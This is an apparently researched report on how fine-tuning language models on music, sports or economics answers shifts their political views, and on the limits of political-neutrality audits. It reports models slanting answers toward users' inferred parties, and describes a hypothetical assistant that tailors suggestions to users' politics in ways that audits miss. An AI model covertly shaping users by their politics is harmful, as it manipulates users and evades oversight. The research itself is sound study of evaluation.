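The researchers then asked the models about subjects outside the training data, from criminal justice to health. A language model scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's, so a negative number is a move to the right. The table gives the average and range of GPT-4.1's shifts across ten subjects, and the average shift for Gemma-3, a smaller model from Google.

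| Training answers | GPT-4.1, average | GPT-4.1, range | Gemma-3, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-coded music | −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Left-coded music | +0.15 | +0.10 to +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Classical music | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Popular music | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Right-wing economics | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Left-wing economics | +0.19 | +0.15 to +0.23 | +0.09 |
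| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.06 |

Training GPT-4.1 on right-coded music answers had about as large an effect as training it on right-wing economics answers. The music training moved the score by 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment, but by only about 0.07 on leisure. The control was 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these barely moved after the economics training, so fine-tuning had not simply pushed every answer in one direction.

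Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views, and a judge scored the replies from 0 (not extreme) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, the model trained on right-wing economics 0.28, and the model trained on right-coded music 0.65.

Many of those prompts are strongly leading. Some, for example, present a bigoted claim as something everyone agrees on. Eight others are plain questions about the model's view of a group or topic, such as immigrants or gay marriage. The judge rated 51% of the right-coded music model's replies to these eight as extreme, and none of the original model's. The music model's rate ranged from 5% for gay marriage to 100% for Asian people.

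Part of the rise in extremity may come from a general tendency to state strong opinions rather than from conservatism. The model trained on left-coded music also became more extreme on the right-wing prompts, scoring 0.28, the same as the model trained on right-wing economics. The music answers in both sets are short and opinionated, and training on them may have produced this tendency.

### How much of the effect comes from taste?

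Graham and colleagues wrote the right-coded music answers to portray a conservative, working-class American, not just someone who likes country music. When a parent asks what to play for the children, the right-coded answer recommends Johnny Cash, Willie Nelson, the Beatles and some Bach, and adds that the lyrics "aren't filthy". The left-coded answer also recommends the Beatles, but tells the parent to let the children sort it out. The answers differ on raising children as well as on music, so the experiment does not isolate musical taste.

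The classical and popular sets come closer to doing so, and their results are less consistent. The model trained on classical answers moved significantly to the right on three subjects and to the left on two, the environment and politics outside the West, and did not move significantly on the other five. The model trained on popular answers moved to the left on all ten subjects.

Even these sets differ in more than music. When asked whether good taste exists, the classical speaker says it does and that people must work to acquire it, while the popular speaker complains about gatekeepers who once dismissed jazz and hip-hop. Someone who objects to cultural elites deciding what counts as good might well have left-leaning views on other subjects, whatever they listen to. A cleaner test would give the same plain answer throughout and change only the name of the genre.

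The style of the answers also affects the size of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the popular-music answers in ChatGPT's usual style but kept their content, the average shift fell from 0.16 to about 0.08. This fits the idea that the model responds to signs of who is speaking, because answers in a standard assistant's voice contain fewer of them.

Many answers in the economics sets argue about taxes and redistribution, so these sets are not lifestyle data. A set of 50 workplace answers, which moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15, is not lifestyle data either. The answers read like ordinary advice from a personnel consultant, but they take sides on pronouns and on why women leave a company. A set of 62 business questions, on topics such as pricing and investment portfolios, is a better example of a slant that a company could miss. Its right-leaning version moved the model by −0.14 and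 its left-leaning version by +0.13.

Graham and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained one model on false advice about food safety, including a claim that the living enzymes in raw milk fight harmful bacteria. The model became extreme in both political directions, scoring 0.63 on the right-wing prompts and 0.60 on the left-wing ones. The researchers noticed that it endorsed claims that challenged mainstream opinion, whichever side they came from. If the model had inferred a character, that character distrusted experts rather than supporting either party.

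Some results are hard to explain as the model taking on a character. The researchers asked models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose right 44.5% of the time, compared with 49% after training on right-wing economics and 36% after left-wing economics. Conservative economists presumably don't turn right more often than other people. The model seems to have connected the political and directional meanings of "right", and similar links between words could account for some of the other shifts.

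### Prompting, other tests and other models

Fine-tuning may bring out only the associations that a few examples in a prompt would. To test this, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. They conclude that prompting indicates the direction of a shift and fine-tuning makes the shift larger.

That is true of the right-wing economics answers, where prompting barely moved the average (−0.01, compared with −0.20 after fine-tuning). It is much less true elsewhere, since prompting produced about three-quarters of the fine-tuning shift for left-wing economics and roughly all of it for popular music. With the classical music answers, prompting moved the model left, while fine-tuning moved it slightly right. The researchers did not report this comparison for the right-coded music answers, which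 had the most striking effects.

All the scores so far depend on a language model as judge. OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, avoids this problem. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and those of Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.05, slightly closer to Democrats. Economics training moved the score to 0.01 or 0.07, depending on the side. Music training had a larger effect, moving it to −0.06 or 0.08.

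The change to −0.06 came mostly from the model becoming less like Democrats. Its match with Democrats fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and its match with the public as a whole fell too. Its match with Republicans rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, so the model did not start answering like a typical Republican. Training on right-wing economics, as one would expect, raised the match with Republicans from 0.66 to 0.70 and left the match with Democrats unchanged.

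The effects on Gemma-3 were weaker and less consistent. Training on balanced economics answers moved it further right than training on right-wing ones did. Right-coded music moved it right on education and cultural taste but left on criminal justice, where GPT-4.1 had moved strongly right. When Gemma-3 had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the results were closer to what was expected. It picked the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 12% after training on right-coded music and 54% after training on left-coded music.

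*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that behaviours such as unsafe advice and flattery spread between domains in a regular pattern across model families. The music results for GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 don't show that regularity for politics.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers for reasons unrelated to the slant of the data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) trained models on both neutral and political texts and found that fine-tuning itself significantly affected their scores on political tests. GPT-4.1 starts out leaning left, so training that weakened its default tendencies could look like a move to the right. Training on the balanced economics answers may have had this effect, and the music experiments had no neutral set for comparison.

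Comparing two opposite sets largely solves this problem, because any general effect of fine-tuning should be similar in both. In GPT-4.1, the gap is 0.37 between right-coded and left-coded music, and 0.19 between classical and popular music. The gap is therefore about half as large when the answers are mainly about musical taste, although those answers still reflect the two speakers' attitudes to elites.

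The researchers trained only one GPT-4.1 model on each set, so they could not tell whether retraining would give the same result. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that some side effects of training data disappear on retraining, as Betley and colleagues had observed. In the same paper, machine-learning researchers predicted side effects correctly in only 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

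Mixing in ordinary data reduces the effect. When Graham and colleagues combined the economics answers with an equal number of general ones, on topics such as programming and productivity, the shift from right-wing economics shrank to −0.02 and remained significant on two of the ten subjects. The shift from left-wing economics shrank by about half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten. They suggest that the rightward shift faded more because it went against GPT-4.1's existing lean. They did not test mixing with the music answers.

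### Fans of Southern and coastal teams

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a lifestyle preference. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on questions about the model's favourite sports team, each answered with just a name, such as "Clemson football". Terry trained one copy on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states, and predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal.

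Terry then asked each copy to rate, from 0 to 9, its support for things like abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The copies' answers differed noticeably from the original model's, but resembled each other and had no clear political lean. Both copies became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both copies occasionally rated theirs at 1.

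These answers may not amount to political views. When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some replies contradicted the rating or made no sense. One copy justified a 9 for abortion with a remark about anxiety and taco ingredients. Another rated gay marriage at 1, then wrote that it had meant 9. The original model nearly always explained its ratings coherently.

Terry suggests two explanations that have little to do with sport. The original model usually answered that it had no opinions, while both copies had learned to state one directly. The training may also have damaged the copies, making some of their new answers noise. Training a third copy to name a favourite colour could have helped distinguish these explanations from an effect of the teams.

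Graham and colleagues cite Terry's study as evidence that training on sports preferences shifts political beliefs, but they don't mention that the study's prediction failed. The result counts against the view that training a model on any taste correlated with politics will also shift its politics. However, a list of team names gives much less information about a speaker than a hundred conversational answers do. Qwen may also have learned weaker links between American teams and politics than GPT-4.1 did. So neither study shows what would happen if someone trained GPT-4.1 on just the names of country singers.

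### From a model's answers to a user's politics

Neither Graham and colleagues nor Terry measured whether the models changed anyone's mind. In the experiments where conversations with AI shifted voters, researchers had told the models to argue for a candidate. A country music station's chatbot would not have that instruction, and most of its users would probably ask about concerts and songs.

If a listener did ask about prison sentences, the reply would be explicitly political, whatever the training data. It could influence her as any other political argument could, whether or not she liked country music.

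Models could also influence users' politics through answers that aren't political. Training GPT-4.1 on right-wing economics moved its answers about cultural taste to the right by 0.13, and training it on left-wing economics moved them to the left by 0.20. Answers on everyday subjects such as food and holidays also shifted. A bank's chatbot might therefore give slightly more conservative-sounding suggestions for a weekend away. These suggestions could affect votes only if users adopted the suggested tastes, and in the earlier camping example, even a large change in one taste moved political views by no more than 0.02 SD.

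## What political neutrality audits test and what they leave out

Before launching its chatbot, the bank might check it for political bias. It would probably use a test published by an AI company. Those tests consist mainly of questions about contested political and social topics, so nobody would check what the chatbot suggests for a weekend away.

In every audit, a person or a program decides what counts as political. For assistants, this usually happens when someone writes the list of questions, for recommender systems when a classifier labels videos or posts, and for advertising when a rule defines a political advertisement.

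### Tests for assistants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from "culturally salient issues" such as gender roles and parenting. One of its models graded each answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

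OpenAI's list of test questions includes some that mention no party or policy, such as "Are young moms happy?", because the answers can be slanted in what they emphasise. But a question about hobbies would be included only if someone thought hobbies were culturally charged. Even then, the grader would look for political slant within a single answer, and a suggestion to take up fishing has none.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure is so low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in one week touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were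 similar, OpenAI's figure would mean that less than 0.2% of political responses showed bias, which is still low. The other 94% or so of conversations could hardly show the kind of bias the method measures. Even on Election Day, about 90% of American conversations with Claude had nothing to do with politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests. One request might ask a model to defend the Democrats' approach to health care, and the other might ask it to defend the Republicans'. A second model checks whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. It also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 politically contentious topics, and the tasks include essays, stories and jokes. Each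 conversation consists of one request and one answer.

Anthropic was still using these pairs when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, with most of the improvement on tasks such as persuasive essays. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports a further slight improvement.

Two other tests in the July document come closer to lifestyle. One checks for stereotypes about groups defined by traits such as age, race and gender, but not by party. The other includes a scenario in which a simulated user wants help with psychographic voter targeting, which means matching political messages to people's personalities and ways of life. This scenario tests whether Claude will help a campaign exploit voters' tastes, not whether Claude itself treats users differently according to their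 politics.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used pairs, but of subjects rather than requests. They asked models to praise or criticise Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, or Islam and Christianity. One judge compared the rhetoric of the two answers, using a list of 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side. A second judge scored how helpful each answer was. The helpfulness score is needed because a model that hedges on everything is consistent but useless. The rhetoric still has to be compared, since a model can be helpful but manipulative if it adopts the slant of every request.

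Their results look much worse than Anthropic's, although the models are not the same versions.

| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test (2025) | Consistent rhetoric, Phan and colleagues (2026) | Helpfulness, Phan and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 38% (GPT-5.5) | 76% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 73% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 25% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |

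All three companies' models are unlikely to have become so much more biased within months. The second test is stricter, and its percentages are averages of a three-point score rather than the share of pairs that passed. So even on explicitly political questions, a model's result depends heavily on what the auditor counts as bias.

Phan and colleagues pair Islam with Christianity, calling Islam left-coded and Christianity right-coded because of their roles in American political argument. Neither religion is a party or a policy, so the researchers are already classing subjects by association. Someone could pair hip-hop with country music in the same way, but the researchers chose subjects that people argue about in politics.

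Independent audits also focus on political subjects. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods: standard political tests, the slant of policy recommendations, the tone of comments on 290 public figures, and the use of two-word phrases that one party favours in Congress. The last method could be applied to text on any subject, but Rozado applied it to policy recommendations and comments about public figures. Phrases such as "southern border" would also seldom appear in advice about holidays.

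*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports a test of six models before Sweden's 2026 election. Researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the roughly 148,000 resulting texts with the parties' positions. Only Grok departed from the middle ground, on migration, crime and gender. This method only works for issues on which parties have taken a position, so it can't be used to test lifestyle preferences such as a taste for fishing or jazz.

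### Auditing real accounts

Nearly all these tests put questions to a model that has no information about the person asking. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states instead sent a set of political questions from their own accounts in the four days before the November 2026 midterms. They did this twice with ChatGPT's memory of their past conversations on and twice with it off. They had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two models from different companies, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side).

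With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The analysis is preliminary and may understate the overall effect of personalisation because, according to the project, models can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

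This shift, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, would be very hard to detect in a single answer. A grader who flags individual responses for bias, as OpenAI's did, could pass nearly all of them. The researchers found the shift because they compared averages and knew who was asking.

Their questions covered candidates, the administration, voting and election news. Nobody asked ChatGPT for a recipe or a playlist, although the participants' accounts would have been a good place to test such requests.

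### What American federal buyers ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The order names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI and sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in their contracts, partly by requesting documents such as usage policies and model cards from sellers.

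The rule covers only bias that a supplier introduces "intentionally". A supplier that secretly trained a model to favour one side would break it, but one that accidentally shifted a model's politics by fine-tuning it on a country music fan's answers probably would not. The order also doesn't define a test, so in practice whoever writes the contract or runs the evaluation decides what counts as political.

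### Counting political videos

Auditors of recommender systems create test accounts and record what the system shows them, because they usually can't question it directly. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 of these experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Each account first watched videos favouring one party, then watched what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos in total. Language models used transcripts to classify videos by whether they were political and which side they favoured.

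Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side.

The partisan comparison leaves out cooking and fishing videos that the classifier labels non-political. If the Republican accounts had also received far more fishing videos, the researchers' records would have included this, but their reported result would be the same. The method also provides little evidence about people who never watch politics, because the accounts began with partisan videos.

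In their experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts rather than individual posts, but they didn't show whether the entertainment accounts the algorithm promoted appealed more to one party's supporters.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than these counts. It requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services, including recommender systems, could harm civic discourse or elections, and to pay for independent audits. This duty doesn't depend on labelling any particular video. However, the platforms assess the risks themselves, and a company that has never considered musical taste a political risk is unlikely to examine it.

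### Advertising rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, classes a message as political if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting for one, unless it is purely private or commercial. It also covers messages that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use personal data to target such messages online, and may not profile them by sensitive data such as their political opinions.

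The first test depends on who is behind a message, so it can cover messages that a classifier would miss. If a party paid a cook to post recipes that never mention politics, the payment could make the posts political advertising, even though a classifier would find nothing political in the transcripts.

The second test is harder to meet for a sponsor with no political ties. A company might secretly promote country music, hoping to move votes to the right. The promotion would be designed to influence voting, but a regulator would also have to show that it was liable to do so, and nobody has shown that an arbitrary taste changes votes. The regulation also concerns advertising and other political promotion, so it wouldn't normally cover a recommender system that moved country music up the feed to keep people listening.

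Some companies have their own restrictions on advertising. In January 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, began removing options that let advertisers target people by their interest in sensitive topics, including political beliefs, causes and figures. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said the ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as politics.

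Both policies depend on the topic. Meta's removes an obvious way to reach liberals, but musicians are not a political topic, so an advertiser could still look for liberals among the followers of a musician with a mostly liberal audience, such as the rapper Dej Loaf. OpenAI's policy keeps advertisements away from conversations about taxes, but not from those about camping.

### Four cases

An assistant might guess from past conversations that one user is conservative and another is liberal, then suggest hunting to the first and pottery to the second when they ask for a new hobby. It would pass OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, which include no questions like this and no users with past conversations. It would also have passed the audit of ChatGPT accounts. Even if a participant had asked about hobbies, the judges would presumably have rated both suggestions 0, since neither favours a party.

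The assistant would fail one definition of neutrality, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls uniform neutrality and writes as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. If x is "Suggest a hobby" and K and L differ only in signs of the user's politics, the two answers should be much the same.

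Some differences are reasonable. If the conservative had mentioned living beside a forest and the liberal had mentioned an art class, the suggestions would be sensible regardless of either person's politics. An auditor would therefore have to hold such facts constant.

A feed might start showing a user more lifestyle creators who sometimes talk about politics, such as cooks and comedians of the kind that Chmel and colleagues called mostly apolitical. About 20% of those creators' videos were political, which gives an audit something to count. Suppose a test account watches 300 videos and 7.4% of them, or about 22, are political, the same share as in the control group's YouTube viewing. If the feed replaces 60 of the 300 with videos from these creators, the expected number of political videos rises to about 30.

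An increase of eight could easily be chance with one account, but it would be clear with a hundred accounts before the change and a hundred after it. An auditor who counted only videos that name parties or candidates might still find no change, because these creators talked about issues rather than parties.

The count would still leave out the trust that the other 80% of the videos build. If a familiar cook is more persuasive than a stranger, ten political videos from the cook would influence viewers more than ten from a news channel, but both would add ten to the count.

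A feed can sort users into clusters by taste, such as country fans and jazz fans, and recommend to each person what others in the cluster enjoy, without any information about users' party. If the clusters also receive different political videos, an auditor can detect this by comparing test accounts with different tastes, but not by comparing accounts that all begin with partisan videos.

If the clusters differ only in music, hobbies and the people they bring together, an auditor can't detect the differences by counting political videos. The feed might still introduce a newcomer to a group in which most people vote the same way. A platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act could cover this if the company thought to include it.

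**A model fine-tuned on tastes** is the easiest of the four to catch, because the change can show up in explicitly political answers, as it did when Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers about music. An auditor who asked the country radio station's chatbot OpenAI's questions would probably notice if it offered conservative opinions as its own. Anthropic's paired prompts are less likely to reveal the change, since a model can lean one way and still write equally good essays for both sides.

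Perhaps nobody will run the test, because the company that built the original model audits it before the radio station changes it. Anthropic notes that businesses using Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow its standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. The station might instead check its 100 training answers for political content, find only songs, and conclude that the chatbot doesn't need a political test.

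### The parallel with fairness research

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms met the same problem earlier. A bank that wants its lending program to ignore race can delete race from the data. But the data may still include postcode, shopping habits and first name, which together can lead the program to treat applicants almost as if race were still included. Researchers call deleting the sensitive attribute fairness through unawareness, and generally consider it inadequate.

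Facebook had a tool that took an advertiser's list of customers and found similar users. After a legal settlement in 2019, it offered a modified version, which no longer used traits such as age and gender, for housing, job and credit advertisements. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022), Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two versions and found that removing these traits could still leave the audiences skewed.

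A person's tastes can together reveal their party, even if each one is only weakly related to it. Deleting party from a user's profile, or removing political interests from an advertiser's menu, leaves those tastes in place. So a company can truthfully say that it doesn't use political data and still treat Democrats and Republicans differently.

The usual remedy in fairness research is to compare outcomes across groups instead of inspecting the inputs, which requires the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Researchers auditing ChatGPT accounts could ask 160 volunteers for their party, but a company that collected the politics of all its users to prove its neutrality would create an obvious risk of misuse.

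The parallel with lending is limited because a loan is valuable in itself, so a difference in who gets one is already a harm. Hobby suggestions should differ between people with different interests, and an unequal share of fishing tips harms nobody unless it changes how people are treated or what they believe.

### The case for narrow audits

One good reason for auditors to keep to explicitly political content is that people can more or less agree on what they are measuring. When Anthropic had Claude and GPT-5 grade the same answers for even-handedness, the two models agreed 92% of the time, and human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Graders would probably agree much less often on whether a suggestion to try raw milk favours the right.

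Narrow tests are also easy to repeat. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so a rival or a critic can repeat the test. Because the company kept the same set of pairs, it could compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. A list of politically coded tastes would need constant revision, since the political association of a brand like Tesla can switch from one side to the other within a few years.

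The known effects of political content are also larger than the earlier estimates for a shift in one taste, so an auditor with a limited budget should start there. Non-political conversations with Claude outnumber political ones by about 16 to 1, so an effect one-sixteenth as large per conversation would add up to the same total. But many of those conversations are about things like computer code, and nobody has measured any political effect from the rest.

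The strongest argument for leaving tastes out of an audit is that no assistant could pass if every taste counted as political. Suppose an auditor checks 100 hobbies for differences between left and right, using the usual threshold at which one test in 20 gives a false alarm. If the tests are independent, an assistant that ignores politics has only a 0.6% chance of passing all of them. Statisticians can correct for false alarms, but the real differences would remain. Some of the student behaviours that Talaifar and colleagues measured differed by politics, and an assistant that responded only to students' interests would reproduce many of those differences.

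Treating everyone alike wouldn't solve the problem. If conservatives like camping slightly more than liberals do, an assistant promotes a conservative taste by suggesting camping to everybody and discourages that taste by never mentioning it. Anthropic similarly notes of its own test that the more dimensions an auditor considers, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed.

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible even for openly political questions. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to having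 many differently biased systems available. Each has a drawback. Uniform neutrality, for example, gives users less control over the answers they get.

Their approach supports narrow audits, since a partial measure can be useful. It also shows why auditors should say which approximation they tested. Another of the eight approximations, reflective neutrality, gives each user a system that shares that user's leanings. The assistant that suggested hunting to the conservative and pottery to the liberal fails uniform neutrality but fits reflective neutrality rather well. A company that didn't specify which kind of neutrality it meant could call the same assistant neutral or biased.

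Even so, a narrow test does not justify a broad claim. OpenAI introduces its evaluation by saying that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and it estimates that less than 0.01% of all responses show political bias. That estimate includes responses about dinner and holidays, but for those subjects it shows only that the grader found almost no political slant in the wording of individual answers. ChatGPT could have recommended different restaurants to Democrats and Republicans throughout the sample without changing the estimate.

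## How to test for influence that carries no political content

An auditor can find out whether ChatGPT recommends different restaurants to Democrats and Republicans just by asking it for restaurants on behalf of both. Finding out whether the recommendations change anyone's politics requires a randomized experiment on real people, probably tens of thousands of them.

### Paired users who ask for everyday advice

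In the cheaper test, the auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in signs of their politics, makes the same non-political request for both, and compares the answers. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models make up details about users, contains suitable requests, such as asking for a weekend itinerary for an unfamiliar city or a birthday gift for $100.

The cues to a user's politics shouldn't also reveal the user's tastes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave simulated users a position on a topic such as abortion or climate change instead of a party label, and the assistants still placed the users' general ideology correctly on a scale from 0 to 10. The auditor could add such a position to each user's profile and then ask for a restaurant recommendation.

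It also helps to vary politics and taste separately, much as Fu and colleagues did with political labels and stated opinions. This gives four users: a conservative and a liberal who like country music, and a conservative and a liberal who like jazz. If the suggestions change with the music but not with the politics, the assistant is responding to what users said they like.

An assistant's answers also vary by chance. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT for three news articles on two different days, it gave the same simulated user mostly different stories, so an auditor has to repeat each request many times. If an assistant suggested hunting to 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals, detecting the gap would take about 390 answers for each group, which a program can collect cheaply.

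Comparing users with the same politics shows how large a gap can arise without any political cause. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group. GPT-3.5's refusals of requests for dangerous or illegal information differed significantly between the sets, so the wording of the introductions could explain some of the differences between groups. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used 13 versions of its test, including some with a long conversation about analytical subjects, to separate the effect of a user's identity from that of a long conversation.

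Using ChatGPT's memory to create two accounts that differ only in politics can be difficult. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study, ChatGPT saved one user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. It argued with the user who opposed them and had not saved that view after 20 messages, so the researchers told it directly to remember. The two accounts therefore differed in their conversations as well as their politics.

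Assistants vary some non-political advice according to who asks. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on how to stop smoking. The models mentioned prescription medicines to teenagers 32 to 67 percentage points less often than to adults, which is partly good medical practice. Five of the six also gave fewer facts to experts than to novices, which is harder to justify.

Politics may affect only some kinds of advice. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) strengthened a partisanship-tracking pattern inside a model. This changed the model's account of what the American Dream means, but not its recommendations for cars or energy sources.

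Using real accounts would make the test more realistic. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants pasted set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, starting a new chat for each. But real Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, region and interests, so a gap between the answers they receive would be harder to interpret. Neither version of the test shows whether people follow the advice, or whether following it affects their politics.

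### Test accounts that begin with a hobby

An auditor can give a new account one lifestyle interest and see whether political material appears in its recommendations. *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026) describes such an audit by ISD, a research group that studies extremism. Its analysts created three accounts for American men aged 29 or 30. Each account watched and liked at least 150 videos about Minecraft, cryptocurrency or stand-up comedy, then replayed the full list three times. For the next two weeks, a program recorded the YouTube homepage every 15 minutes.

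Only 3% to 8% of the recommendations were news or politics, and ISD found no ideological slant in them. In the creator experiment, political videos made up a similar share (7.4%) of what the control group watched on YouTube. But the accounts in the audit never clicked on a recommendation during the two weeks, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who does.

For *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) set up TikTok and YouTube Shorts accounts posing as boys aged 16 and 18, and searched for subjects such as football, gaming and gym tips. They scrolled through 400 recommended videos per account. Of the last 50 on each account, they classed between 60% and 88% as toxic, a category that ranged from "alpha male" advice to anti-feminist, right-wing and conspiracy videos. On the 16-year-old's TikTok account, right-wing commentary grew from none of the first 50 videos to 78%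 of the last 50.

The researchers had watched and liked every problematic video they were offered, which probably explains much of the increase. They had also searched for "hot girls" and "men's mental health". A boy who skipped the problematic videos might have had a very different feed. No account started from another interest, such as cookery, and then liked problematic videos, so the study can't show whether gym and gaming videos led to them especially quickly.

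*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated accounts with different interests. Half of the 160 accounts watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, and half watched style, how-to and personal videos. All of them also aimed a fifth of their clicks at news and politics. Near the end of the test, 13.4% of recommendations to the car, sport and gaming accounts were political, compared with 17.2% for the others. The car, sport and gaming accounts got more recommendations about crime and defence, while the others got more about international affairs and culture.

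The political lean of the videos differed less. Right-leaning videos made up about 12% of the political recommendations in both groups. Left-leaning videos made up 23% for the car, sport and gaming accounts and 18% for the others, but this gap could be due to chance. All the accounts had sought out politics, so the results may not apply to people who never do. YouTube's category for personal videos is also broad and may include political commentary.

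Some feeds contain so little politics that an auditor would need many accounts. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the 2024 American election. Even those that engaged only with news and politics got an average of 1.6 political videos per browsing session.

The auditor should also check that the feed's recommendations reflect the hobby before concluding that the hobby doesn't lead to politics. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations noticeably partisan.

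Such audits can detect a route from a hobby to political videos, but they can't measure whether anyone's political views change, because test accounts have no views.

### Simulated viewers with and without the recommendations

When a fishing fan's feed fills with conservative videos, the fan's own choices may be the cause. To separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's, researchers can compare an account that copies a real person's choices with accounts that follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation.

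In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, 32 from people who watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one played the top recommendation beside the current video, one played a random recommendation beside it, and one played a random recommendation from the homepage.

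The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the one that kept copying the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another experiment, accounts switched from a far-right history to a centrist one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

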